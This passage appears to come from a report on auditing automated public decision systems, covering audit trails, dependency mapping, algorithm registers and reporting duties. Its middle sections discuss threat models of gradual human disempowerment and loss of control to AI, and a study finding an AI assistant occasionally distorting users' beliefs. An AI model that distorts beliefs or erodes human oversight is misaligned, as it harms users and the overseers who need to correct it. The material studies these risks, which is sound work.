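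Regulators responded by ending the collection of personally identifiable information. In March 2026, the SEC also announced that the operators could delete all data more than three years old and create some interim links between events only when a regulator asked for them (SEC, 2026). These and earlier savings reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

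In April 2026, the SEC asked whether it needed the trail at all. The exchanges that run it replied that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulatory body and another owner, also called the trail's role essential. The exchanges and FINRA have an interest in defending a system they helped to build, but the SEC reached the same conclusion. In November, it proposed to keep the trail and take direct control of it, because ownership by 29 organisations had made it difficult to administer (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*). Congress would pay the SEC's share of the costs.

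Welfare agencies could copy the useful parts of this design by recording each decision with a common case number, an exact time, the software version and a reference to any earlier decision it relied on. They should also settle who owns the record before they build it, since the financial regulators are still trying to settle ownership of theirs.

Privacy is a greater obstacle in welfare than in finance. A complete trail of benefit, housing and childcare decisions would be a file on every poor family in the country, and removing names might not hide who they were. But the agencies would not have to pool all their data. To measure overlap, an auditor can link the records of a few hundred people and then delete the links. To reverse an error for everyone it affected, the agencies need to know which later decisions relied on which earlier ones, and each could keep that list itself.

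### Mapping the dependencies

An auditor can start with one refusal, write down where each piece of data came from, and then do the same for the bodies that supplied it. Contracts and data-sharing agreements will give her a first draft. She should check it against the systems' logs, because officials may have added connections that no agreement mentions. For the three agencies, she might end up with this:

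| Agency | Supplier | Model | Source of earnings data | Who uses its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Firm A | Model 1 | Payroll feed | Housing agency |
| Housing | Firm B | Model 1, under licence from Firm A | Payroll feed and the benefits decision | Debt collection office |
| Childcare | Firm C | Its own fixed rules | Payroll feed | No other body |

Two of the three agencies use the same model, and all three depend on the payroll feed, but a list of suppliers would make their systems look separate.

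To find shared models, the auditor should ask every supplier for each model's identifier, version and training data. Bommasani and colleagues used identifiers to find the 42 models that companies shared, but warned that this method would miss a shared model if it had two identifiers. So the auditor should also run the same test cases through each pair of systems. If the scores match to the last decimal place on a hundred varied cases, the models are almost certainly the same. If the scores differ but the systems make the same mistakes, they may share training data, or the cases may be difficult.

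She needs to know how each data source defines what it records, as well as the source's name. If the payroll feed records earnings before tax but the childcare rules refer to earnings after tax, childcare refusals may be wrong even when the feed is accurate.

Finding out who uses an agency's decisions is usually harder, since the agency may not know. The access logs for its database show which bodies have looked up its decisions, and the auditor can ask those bodies what they did with them. She can then check whether the housing agency reduced the rent of 20 tenants who won benefit appeals. If 15 of them are still paying the full amount, most of the corrections are not carrying over to rents, even though the benefits agency has recorded every case as resolved.

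She can also use the map to decide which dependency to investigate first. A fault in the payroll feed affects all three agencies, while replacing Firm B would affect only one. Suppose she calculates that about 10,000 people would be refused by all three agencies if the eligibility rules were applied correctly, but estimates from a linked sample that 14,000 actually are. To explain the roughly 4,000 additional people, she should start by comparing the payroll feed with their payslips.

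## Judging whether human control is shrinking across government

A map of three agencies covers a small part of a national government, which may run hundreds of automated programmes. Human control could decline across all of them without any single change looking alarming. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control over the wider economy disappearing through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

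### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which also appeared as the conference paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, develops this worry into a general theory. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power, because AI would outcompete them in almost every role. Earlier accounts of losing control to AI mostly involved a sudden takeover.

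People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them less visibly, because institutions cannot function without people. Suppose a minister secretly ordered the fictional benefits agency to refuse every family with a foreign surname. Caseworkers would have to carry out the order, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. Software would apply it to every claim overnight. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with software therefore loses a check that isn't written into law, even if claimants keep all their legal rights.

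A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and that reason weakens if most income comes from machines instead. Culture has also depended on human work, because a way of life that left people unable to support themselves could not last long, but that limit disappears once AI does the work.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to cause losses in the others. A company that profits from automation can pay for campaigns in its favour, a public used to AI advice may come to see human officials as slow, and a government that relies on the company's software may hesitate to regulate it. They think the result could be effectively irreversible. In the milder form, people lose influence relative to AI systems but may still live well, while in the extreme form they can no longer secure what they need.

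They propose measures for detecting the process in each area. The economic ones include the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content AI produces and to what extent people form relationships with it. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services. Most of these figures measure how much AI is present, which is easier to measure than how much control people have lost. Laws also became complicated long before AI, so linking a rise in their complexity to software would require other evidence.

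### What the critics dispute

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a short post on an economics blog, asks Kulveit and his co-authors whether people were ever in control. A democratic majority that wants a company to switch off a particular data centre already cannot be sure of getting its way, because the company has legal protections. But people who never had full control can still lose some of what they had, so an auditor needs to compare how much control they had at two dates.

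Marginal Revolution also argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to unite either, so the post predicts that checks and balances will last. This is a good argument against a conspiracy, but Kulveit and his co-authors do not predict one. Retired people are a harder case for their theory, because they do little paid work and many governments still treat them well. This is probably because they vote, so the vote may protect people even when institutions do not need their labour.

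*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, gives reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power. If people own the machines, they receive the income from them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies could ask accurate AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The author concludes that the convincing versions of the theory either need AI to be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims people do not want, or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those.

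Software aligned with its developer's wishes could still help institutions drift away from the public's interests, but software aligned with the considered wishes of all humanity presumably would not. A benefit claimant would hardly find it more reassuring for a few ministers and company owners to hold all the power than for humans to lose control. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy, because better-aligned software would not take power away from those few people.

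According to the notes, handing decisions to a competent, well-aligned system might increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want. A gradual problem also leaves time to respond once it appears.

Others expect people to resist. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and portray people as onlookers. Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers have more recently demanded rules on AI through their union. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

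Some of the evidence from government supports Jedlička. Students protested against the A-level algorithm, and Australian senators voted to let assessors overrule the aged care tool, but both changes were easy to see. Robodebt lasted for years while the first tribunal rulings against it went unpublished. People can resist a change, or respond to a gradual problem as it appears, only if they notice it. Jedlička also describes how sunk costs and organisational routines make early choices hard to reverse, which supports the theory he criticises.

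### Defining control and detecting its decline

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that writers on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be achieved, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining any. For example, if a faulty payroll feed keeps families from money that parliament meant them to have, parliament has lost some control, even though the feed has no goals.

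They argue that control has four requirements. At the fictional agency, an auditor might look for their loss as follows:

| Requirement | How the agency could lose it | What to compare over time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Nobody can change the earnings limit without the supplier | Months from a decision to change the limit to the first payments under it |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Nobody collects figures on wrongful refusals | Share of known faults that reach someone able to fix them |
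| Enough capacity to deal with disturbances | The staff who could assess claims by hand have left | Claims that one office can decide in a week without the software |
| Goals that fit together | The supplier earns more by closing cases quickly than by deciding them correctly | Contract targets that conflict with the law |

Chin and colleagues add that judgments about control depend on whose control is meant and at what level. If a minister takes a power away from caseworkers, the caseworkers lose control and the minister may gain it. Anyone who claims that "people" are losing control therefore has to specify which people.

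Other recent work defines power mathematically. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from a person's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment as the gap between what a person could have attained at the start and what is actually attained. It also requires a measure of power to reflect the ability to steer events rather than luck. By that standard, a claimant whose benefit rises because of a generous budget is better off but no more powerful. These definitions suit individuals better than governments. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves out people's influence over what others can attain, which makes up most of a legislature's power.

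A single measurement cannot show a decline in human control. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn that armed forces might not detect a decline until they had already ceded authority, and suggest repeated measurements. Looking for a culprit may not help either. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintended risk that arises from interactions between many parties.

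Nobody knows how fast such a decline would happen. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative model of government around 2049, assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year and another 9% through disuse. It also tests erosion rates from 3% to 15%. On its own, the lowest rate would leave 54% of the original capacity after twenty years, and the highest would leave 4%. One study cited in support of the 8% found that people relying on AI lost 10–15% of a skill each month, which would add up to more than 70% in a year if it continued. The model can illustrate how capacity might disappear, but its evidence does not establish a rate.

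### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, and the other two authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers studied "situational disempowerment". People are disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values or does afterwards, so the researchers' software rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In one group of conversations, users kept asking what to write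 to a romantic interest and appeared to send the assistant's words with little or no change.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a public body should be wary of treating user satisfaction as evidence that people remain in control.

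The study cannot show whether institutions are becoming less responsive. Privacy restrictions limited it to single transcripts, and Sharma and colleagues describe the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the one they measured. They suggest the two could be connected. If teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work does not reflect human values, important work could drift away from those values. But the 1.5 million conversations do not record who can change a law or a threshold, so neither the low rate nor the apparent rise shows whether a structural loss of control is happening.

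### What true reasons leave undetermined

Refusal letters have the same limitation. A letter cites a rule and the facts the agency applied it to, but structural loss is a change over time in who can set or reverse such rules. People can have that ability for years without using it, and losing it may not change the outcome of any decision.

Two hypothetical countries have identical benefits agencies. Each agency refuses 20,000 claims a year for ten years, always because the applicant earns more than the €1,300 limit, and every refusal letter truthfully states this reason. In Country A, ministers review the limit each year, could change it within a week, and choose to keep it. Ministers in Country B could also change it within a week at first, but by the tenth year the supplier owns the code, the officials who understood it have retired, and a change would take three years. The 200,000 letters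 sent in each country could still be identical.

Even a complete collection of letters is therefore not enough to tell which country has lost control. The argument does not show that any real government resembles Country B, or that letters are worthless as evidence. If parliament raised the limit to €1,400 in January and letters still cited €1,300 in December, a reader would have good reason to suspect that parliament could no longer change the rule in practice. But if nobody tries to change the rule, the letters contain no such evidence.

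### Could better reasons fill the gap?

Defenders of individual explanations might reply that these letters contain too little information. Each letter could also be required to state who set the limit, under what legal power, and who approved the current version of the software. Lazar's publicity requirement calls for much the same record. Over ten years, the letters might show that approval had passed from a minister to a junior official and then to the supplier. This would be evidence of structural loss, so the argument does not apply to every letter an agency could write.

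In Country B, however, every letter would still name the minister, because the law gives her the power to set the limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that a human may keep nominal authority over decisions without meaningful control of the results. It uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which human experts are present only to absorb liability. A record of formal authority would overstate how much control humans have in such an arrangement.

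A duty to give reasons might also protect human control, even if it doesn't reveal how much control remains. An agency that has to explain every refusal may avoid software whose results nobody can explain, and it may automate more slowly if explanations take up staff time. The Court of Justice's ruling that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain gives agencies a reason to prefer simpler systems. But the duty slows automation only while reasons are expensive to produce. A fixed-rule program can fill in a letter at almost no cost, and online platforms filed billions of statements of reasons, many in standard wording, while continuing to automate their decisions. The duty could speed up delegation to software if an agency found a program's reasons easier to defend in court than a caseworker's judgement.

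An agency could keep the process slow by requiring an official to approve each explanation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends some such deliberate friction so that people think before they approve. It also warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought. An official who had to check 200 explanations in a 7.5-hour working day would have just over two minutes for each.

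The best reply is that one person can ask who had the power to decide differently, which the ordinary decision letter leaves out. By asking this, an applicant for Australian aged care could have discovered the ban on overrides.

Her answer would still describe one programme on one date. She could not learn that people had lost a power unless she knew they once had it, and an agency may keep no record of who could do what ten years ago. The official who answers may also be wrong, as the aged care department may have been about its own legal framework. Claimants in a hundred programmes could find a decline without access to any agency's files if they asked the same question every two years and compared the answers. They would then be investigating government as a whole, and the questions and answers would need to stay comparable.

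### Five per cent a year

Suppose that people make every decision in a government today, and that 5% of the decisions they still make pass to software each year. After $t$ years, the share that people still make is:

$$s_t = (1 - 0.05)^t$$

This gives 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. Each step looks small. A government serving four years hands over about 19% of the decisions it inherited, and an official who joins in the tenth year may regard 60% as normal. The annual drop also shrinks, from 5% of the original total in the first year to 1.9% in the twentieth, so an annual report could truthfully state that automation was slowing.

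The 5% is an assumption, and the formula supposes that people never take a decision back. If $d$ is the share of their remaining decisions that people hand over each year, and $r$ is the share of software's decisions that they take back, then:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-d)\,s_t + r\,(1-s_t)$$

With $d$ at 5% and $r$ at 2%, people would still make 45% of decisions after twenty years instead of 36%, and the share would eventually settle at $r/(r+d)$, or about 29%. Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit's group partly about whether $r$ will be large enough to matter. A duty to give reasons would affect $d$ instead. If it halved $d$ to 2.5% and people took nothing back, their share would take forty years to fall to 36% instead of twenty, and the extra time would be valuable if somebody used it to check what was happening.

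People can make a smaller share of decisions without losing control, because some decisions matter far more than others. If a minister sets an agency's earnings limit and software applies it to the year's 100,000 claims, people make about 0.001% of the decisions, yet they may control the programme well. If caseworkers signed all 100,000 claims but nobody could change the limit, people would make every decision and control very little. Counting only major decisions, as Kulveit and his co-authors propose for companies, would help, but someone would have to decide which ones are major.

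The human share of decisions can also fall when no decisions have moved from people to software. Suppose caseworkers decide all 100,000 claims an agency receives each year and pay 80,000 of them. The agency then introduces software that recalculates every payment monthly. This adds 960,000 decisions a year, so the human share drops from 100% to about 9%, even though caseworkers still decide every claim.

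*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not show that people have been permanently disempowered, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Losing a skill does not necessarily reduce people's power either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still go where she wants until the GPS fails, so an auditor should also ask whether a replacement is available.

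The auditor could learn more by following the same 50 programmes and checking every two years whether officials can change the main rule within a month. She should ask to see a recent change or a trial run, since a written assurance might describe only their legal powers. Suppose officials can do this in 40 programmes at first and in 30 two years later, because they have lost the ability in 11 and gained it in one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The 50 should include some programmes that use little or no software. If officials had lost as much control over those, she would have to look for a cause other than software, such as outsourcing or staff cuts.

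## Choosing and enforcing public reporting duties

An auditor who wants to follow 50 automated programmes for several years needs a list to choose them from and statistics that every agency calculates in the same way. A legislature can provide for both by creating an aggregate transparency duty, which is a legal duty to publish or report information about a system or a body of decisions rather than a single case. Several governments already have similar duties, but most of their rules only require agencies to disclose that a system exists and what it is for, not how it treats people.

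### Public registers

Since 2022, the Netherlands has had an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems that public bodies use. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the register held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 organisations had joined.

One entry in the Algorithm Register covers a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. The entry gives the tool's purpose, classes it as "impactful", names the type of impact assessment and shows that the tool is in use. A care provider can learn from this that software may have moved her up the queue, but not how many providers it moved up or how many of them had anything wrong. The entry also gives the date of its last change, but that date changes whether the inspectorate corrects a spelling mistake or describes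 a new threshold.

Amsterdam has published 69 descriptions of algorithms. Maastricht has joined the register without publishing any, and Gouda has not joined. When a city has published no descriptions, a reader cannot tell whether it uses no algorithms or has not described the ones it uses.

The Netherlands Court of Audit measured the gap by asking 70 government organisations which AI systems they had. Tweakers' *Rekenkamer* reports that they named 433, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the register. The 433 included experiments and discontinued systems, and only 120 were in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register covered only 18% of them. The register has grown a great deal since then, so its coverage has probably improved, but the growth in entries doesn't show by how much because agencies have presumably bought more software too.

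The Dutch Ministry of Finance counted 84 impactful algorithms at the tax authority. It had dealt with 39, publishing 35 entries, and planned to finish in 2025. The separate agency that pays childcare benefit was to follow in 2026. That order is unfortunate, because the best-known harm from Dutch government automation involved childcare benefit. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) recount how an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and how officials told families who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs.

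Dutch politicians have argued for years about making registration compulsory. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, the state secretary decided against a legal duty for the time being. He preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's internal auditor to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Five months later, the data protection authority rated progress on registration "insufficient" for the second time running. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), only a selection of algorithms is public because there is almost no obligation. Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector* adds that the authority expects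 that a duty would increase the number of entries and improve their quality.

Whether or not registration is compulsory, somebody has to find out what is missing. An auditor can estimate this by compiling a second list from another source, such as procurement records. If the register contains $n_1$ systems, the procurement records contain $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the total number of systems is roughly:

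$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

With 40 systems in the register, 60 in the procurement records and 20 in both, the estimated total is 120 systems, so the register covers about a third. This assumes that being in one list doesn't make a system more likely to be in the other. Large, well-known systems tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. Software that an agency wrote for itself may never appear in procurement records.

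The British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. In a minister's written answer, *Government Departments*, Murray (2026) said that departments were adding more in a "phased mandatory rollout". Progress on government AI generally has been slow, and in May 2026 the head of the technology department moved most of the deadlines for the committee's recommendations from early 2026 to autumn or later, according to the summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

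### Inventories and impact assessments

American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, and a White House memorandum of April 2025 kept the requirement to publish them. Readers can usefully compare one year's list with the next if the lists are accurate. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted some incomplete or inaccurate data about the uses they reported.

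The inventories also cover only AI used by federal agencies. They leave out the software that American states use to decide who gets food aid. A simple federal program that averaged people's incomes, as Robodebt did, might not count as AI.

Before a Canadian federal department starts using an automated system, it answers a risk questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the results. The answers produce a percentage score that puts the system at one of four levels, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. Suppose a system scores 55%, which is level III. If the department reports enough safeguards, a deduction lowers the system to level II, where software may decide alone. Rewarding safeguards seems reasonable, but it means the department's own answers help determine whether a person must make the final decision.

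The questionnaire describes a plan, and Canadian visa applicants still had to guess at the criteria after it was published. Canada's rules also require departments to publish information on how effectively their systems meet programme objectives. This is closer to evidence about results, but a department could comply by publishing an average processing time.

### The AI Act's duties for whole systems

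The EU's AI Act sets three duties of this kind for high-risk systems. Under Article 49, suppliers must register such systems in an EU database, and public bodies must register that they use them. Under Article 27, a public body must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, describing whom the system will affect, what harm it might do and how people will oversee it. The body must report the results to a regulator and put a summary in the database. Under Article 72, the supplier must monitor how the system performs in use, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems.

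Post-market monitoring is therefore the duty most likely to produce evidence of what a system did, but nobody has to publish the results. Regulators may ask for them and must then protect confidential information. In policing, migration and border control, even the register entries go into a non-public section of the database.

For benefits systems, the Omnibus postponed the rights assessment to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the sections on registration and monitoring, so on a plain reading those duties have applied since August 2026. An agency or supplier could dispute this date on the same grounds as for Article 86. They could also make the practical argument that a supplier's registration includes documents it need not prepare before December 2027. Legal 500's *Algorithmic Transparency At Work* (2026) treats the high-risk obligations as postponed to that date. An auditor should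 not count on a useful database before then. For older systems, agencies may claim the grace period to August 2030.

Busuioc and her co-authors analysed an early draft of the Act and concluded that its rules on information were mainly about secrecy. They distinguish disclosure, where outsiders see the documents or data for themselves, from communication, where an organisation describes what it has kept hidden. An organisation that writes the description can choose what to include, and outsiders have no way to check it. Legislators later added the rights assessment and the duty on public bodies to register their own use. But both consist of descriptions that the public body writes about itself, so the criticism applies to them too.

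### Australia's disclosure rules

Australia's Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish details of their decision-making powers and the rules they use when making decisions about the public. In October 2025, the Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four (17%) disclosed that they did so, and that none had published policies on automated decisions. According to Mondaq, another 39% mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and 43% did not mention them.

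An agency with authority to automate decisions may not use it, so the 83% of agencies that disclosed no automation were not necessarily hiding something. Outside evidence suggested that two agencies automated decisions in addition to the four that said they did. If those six were the only users, 67% of users had disclosed it, and if all 23 were users, 17% had. The Commissioner could not tell from public information which figure was closer to the truth, and neither can citizens.

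One regulator stated that it did not use AI without human oversight. Yet the official explanation of one of its legal instruments confirmed that a program in its online portal calculated fees. Both statements can be true if the fee calculator isn't AI. The Commissioner therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision-making, from simple calculators to machine learning, and publish a list of the decisions they automate.

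A further duty starts on 10 December 2026 for agencies and companies covered by Australian privacy law. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that it covers programs that use personal information to make, or substantially and directly inform, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Even a spreadsheet with formulas can count. The organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it informs. Organisations that fail to comply risk civil penalties. An organisation may withhold commercially confidential information, but only if disclosure could harm commercial interests and not merely attract criticism.

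The privacy regulator consulted in May on what phrases such as "substantially and directly related" should mean, using fictional cases that included generative AI recommending who is eligible for aged care (IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026)). Whatever the regulator decides, the duty does not require agencies to publish figures on how many decisions they automate, whom they refuse or how often they are wrong.

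Robodebt is a good test of such a rule. If the duty had existed in 2017, the department could have met it by writing that software used tax records and reported income to help decide whether people owed money. Some recipients would have learned from this accurate statement that a computer was involved, but not that it averaged their income or that tribunal members kept finding against the method.

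### Telling workers and their representatives

Spain requires companies to give similar information to workers' representatives and to individual workers. Since 2021, companies have had to tell representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions. According to Legal 500's article on algorithmic transparency, since 5 October 2026 they must also inform, in writing, each worker whose contract lasts more than four weeks. This information covers the criteria and operating rules of systems that determine matters such as pay, shifts and dismissal.

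The pairing makes sense because the worker knows what happened to her, while her representatives can compare what happened to many people. A welfare charity with a legal right to see the benefits agency's rules could do the same for claimants without having to reconstruct the rules from donated letters. But the Spanish duty covers only how a system works, so the representatives would still have to collect its results themselves.

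The position at the end of November 2026 is as follows:

| Instrument | What it adds | Who can read it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | Purpose, category and type of impact assessment | Anyone | 1,450 entries in June; no general legal duty |
| British records | Descriptions in a common format | Anyone | Phased mandatory rollout |
| US inventories | A yearly list of AI uses | Anyone | Kept by the 2025 memorandum |
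| Canadian assessments | A department's own answers about risk | Anyone | In force |
| AI Act registration | Entries by suppliers and public bodies | Anyone, except for policing, migration and border control | Disputed until December 2027 |
| AI Act rights assessment | Expected harms and plans for oversight | Regulator; summary for the public | December 2027 |
| AI Act monitoring | Performance in use and interactions | Supplier; regulator on request | Disputed until December 2027 |
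| Australian privacy policies | Kinds of data and decisions | Anyone | From 10 December 2026 |
| Spanish workplace rules | Criteria and operating rules | Each worker and workers' representatives | In force |

### A reporting duty for the benefits agency

None of these instruments makes an agency publish refusals by group or say how often people change the software's results. Parliament could require the fictional benefits agency to report both, along with four other things:

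| What the agency reports | How often | Who reads it | What triggers an investigation | Sign of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by group and software version | Every quarter | Public; auditor for small groups | A group's refusal rate moves by more than chance would explain | Refusals fall while "withdrawn" claims rise |
| Override and reversal rates | Every quarter | Public | Either rate halves or doubles in a year | The agency settles more appeals just before the hearing |
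| Blind re-decisions of 500 claims | Every year and after a major update | Auditor, who publishes the results | More than 5% of refusals are wrong | Officials edit files after the auditor selects them |
| Rule changes and who approved them | Within ten days | Public; auditor for fraud checks | Test results change but the log shows no new rule | Many small changes, each below the level that needs approval |
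| Dependencies on other systems | On every change, with a yearly check | Linked agencies and auditor; summary for the public | A corrected decision doesn't reach a linked agency within a month | Access logs show connections missing from the list |
| Who may halt the system, and the latest test | Every year | Parliament and public | Staff cannot stop automated refusals within a day | Every test takes place in the same well-staffed office |

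The numbers are only suggestions. Parliament should set the limits, not the agency, because deciding how many wrong refusals a country will accept before it investigates is a political choice, as Pamuk would insist.

### Outcomes by group

*Algoritmes getoetst*, a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) on its own tests of government algorithms, recommended checking continually for bias during both design and use. An agency could begin with a quarterly table of outcomes, which takes little work to produce.

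The software version matters because an annual figure can hide when the refusal rate changed. This year the agency refused 9,000 of its 30,000 self-employed claimants, or 30%. If it refused 20% of those who applied from January to March, the same rate as the year before, it must have refused a third of those who applied after the April update. If the software version were listed beside each figure, an auditor would know which update to examine.

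Refusal rates vary a little even when the software does not, so the trigger has to allow for the size of the group. A reasonable rule is to investigate when:

$$|p_1 - p_2| > 3\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the group's refusal rates in the two quarters, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are its numbers of claims, and $p$ is its refusal rate across both quarters. For a group with 7,500 claims a quarter and a refusal rate of about 20%, a change of two percentage points triggers an investigation. For a group with 200 claims, the trigger is 12 points. Twenty groups would give 80 comparisons a year, and chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in five years. At the usual 5% significance level, chance would trigger four a year, and officials would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

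The agency should compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. If it compared each quarter with the one before, a refusal rate that rose by 1.5 points every quarter would never reach the two-point trigger, although it would rise by six points a year. Reaching the trigger shouldn't count as proof of unfairness, because the mix of applicants may have changed.

An agency under pressure could also lower its reported refusal rate by recording some refusals as something else. Suppose the rate for self-employed people drops from 33% to 25%, while the share of their claims recorded as withdrawn rises from 2% to 10%. The total share of claims that end without payment is still 35%. Parliament can make this visible by requiring the agency to report every claim under some outcome, so that the numbers add up to the total received.

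Detailed tables can reveal individuals. If a village office refused one self-employed widow, her neighbours may be able to work out who she is. Agencies usually leave out small numbers, but readers can sometimes recover them. If a table shows 42 refusals in total and 39 among employees, readers can subtract to find that the missing number is three. To prevent this, the agency would have to withhold a second number or round the total.

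When an agency withholds figures on small groups, it may hide how it treats the group it treats worst. The auditor should therefore receive the full figures in confidence, and the agency should combine data from several offices or years until a group is large enough to report on publicly.

### Errors and the cost of finding them

A random sample of 500 claims would contain only about 100 refusals. If 15% of refusals were wrong, the auditor's estimate would have a margin of about seven points either way. By drawing 250 refusals and 250 payments separately, she could reduce this to about four and a half points. She would then have to weight the results, since refusals are only a fifth of all decisions:

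$$e = 0.2\,e_r + 0.8\,e_p$$

If 15% of refusals and 1% of payments were wrong, the overall error rate $e$ would be 3.8%. A simple average of the two rates would give 8%.

Separate error rates are more informative than the total. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call the pattern of error rates across types of mistake and groups of people an "error profile". They regard a public body as the public's agent, which may use secrecy to serve its own interests instead. A programme in which 15% of refusals but only 1% of approvals are wrong may suit a minister who has promised savings. The agency should then have to justify the difference, and disclose more if it cannot.

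They think the public should already be worried if an agency cannot produce an error profile. They expect the objection that nobody knows the right answers, and reply that a duty to report errors gives agencies a reason to find those answers. This reply is fairly convincing for a benefits programme, because experienced officials can decide a sample of claims again under the statute. It is less convincing for software that predicts crime or illness, because the right answer may not be known for years.

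If two officials each spend two hours on a claim, 500 claims would take 2,000 hours. At €50 an hour, the agency would spend €100,000 a year, or €1 for each claim it receives. The quarterly counts should cost less once the software records them. If an agency would have to rebuild its software to count overrides, it probably has not been monitoring its caseworkers' decisions closely.

The cost argument is much stronger for small public bodies. A town that decides 500 claims a year can't reasonably decide all of them three times. The Dutch data protection authority observes that smaller organisations often fall behind because they have little capacity to control new technology. Even large ones complain, and Tweakers' *Minister van Justitie* reports that the Dutch justice minister said registering algorithms took considerable effort and came with no extra money. Parliament could pay a national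 team to draw one sample from all the towns that use the same software, which would also produce a better estimate than each town could make alone.

The agency must not choose the reviewers or know in advance which files they will see. The Board of Veterans' Appeals showed the risk of letting an organisation measure its own accuracy when it has a reason to want a high score.

### Rule changes and secrecy

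A log of rule changes is reliable only if officials record every change. An auditor can check it by keeping 1,000 old claims and running them through each new version of the software. If 40 results change and the log lists no new rule, someone has left something out. Unlike the quarterly table, this test uses the same claims each time, so it isn't affected by changes in who applies. It works less well if the software's results are partly random, because the auditor would need to run each claim several times.

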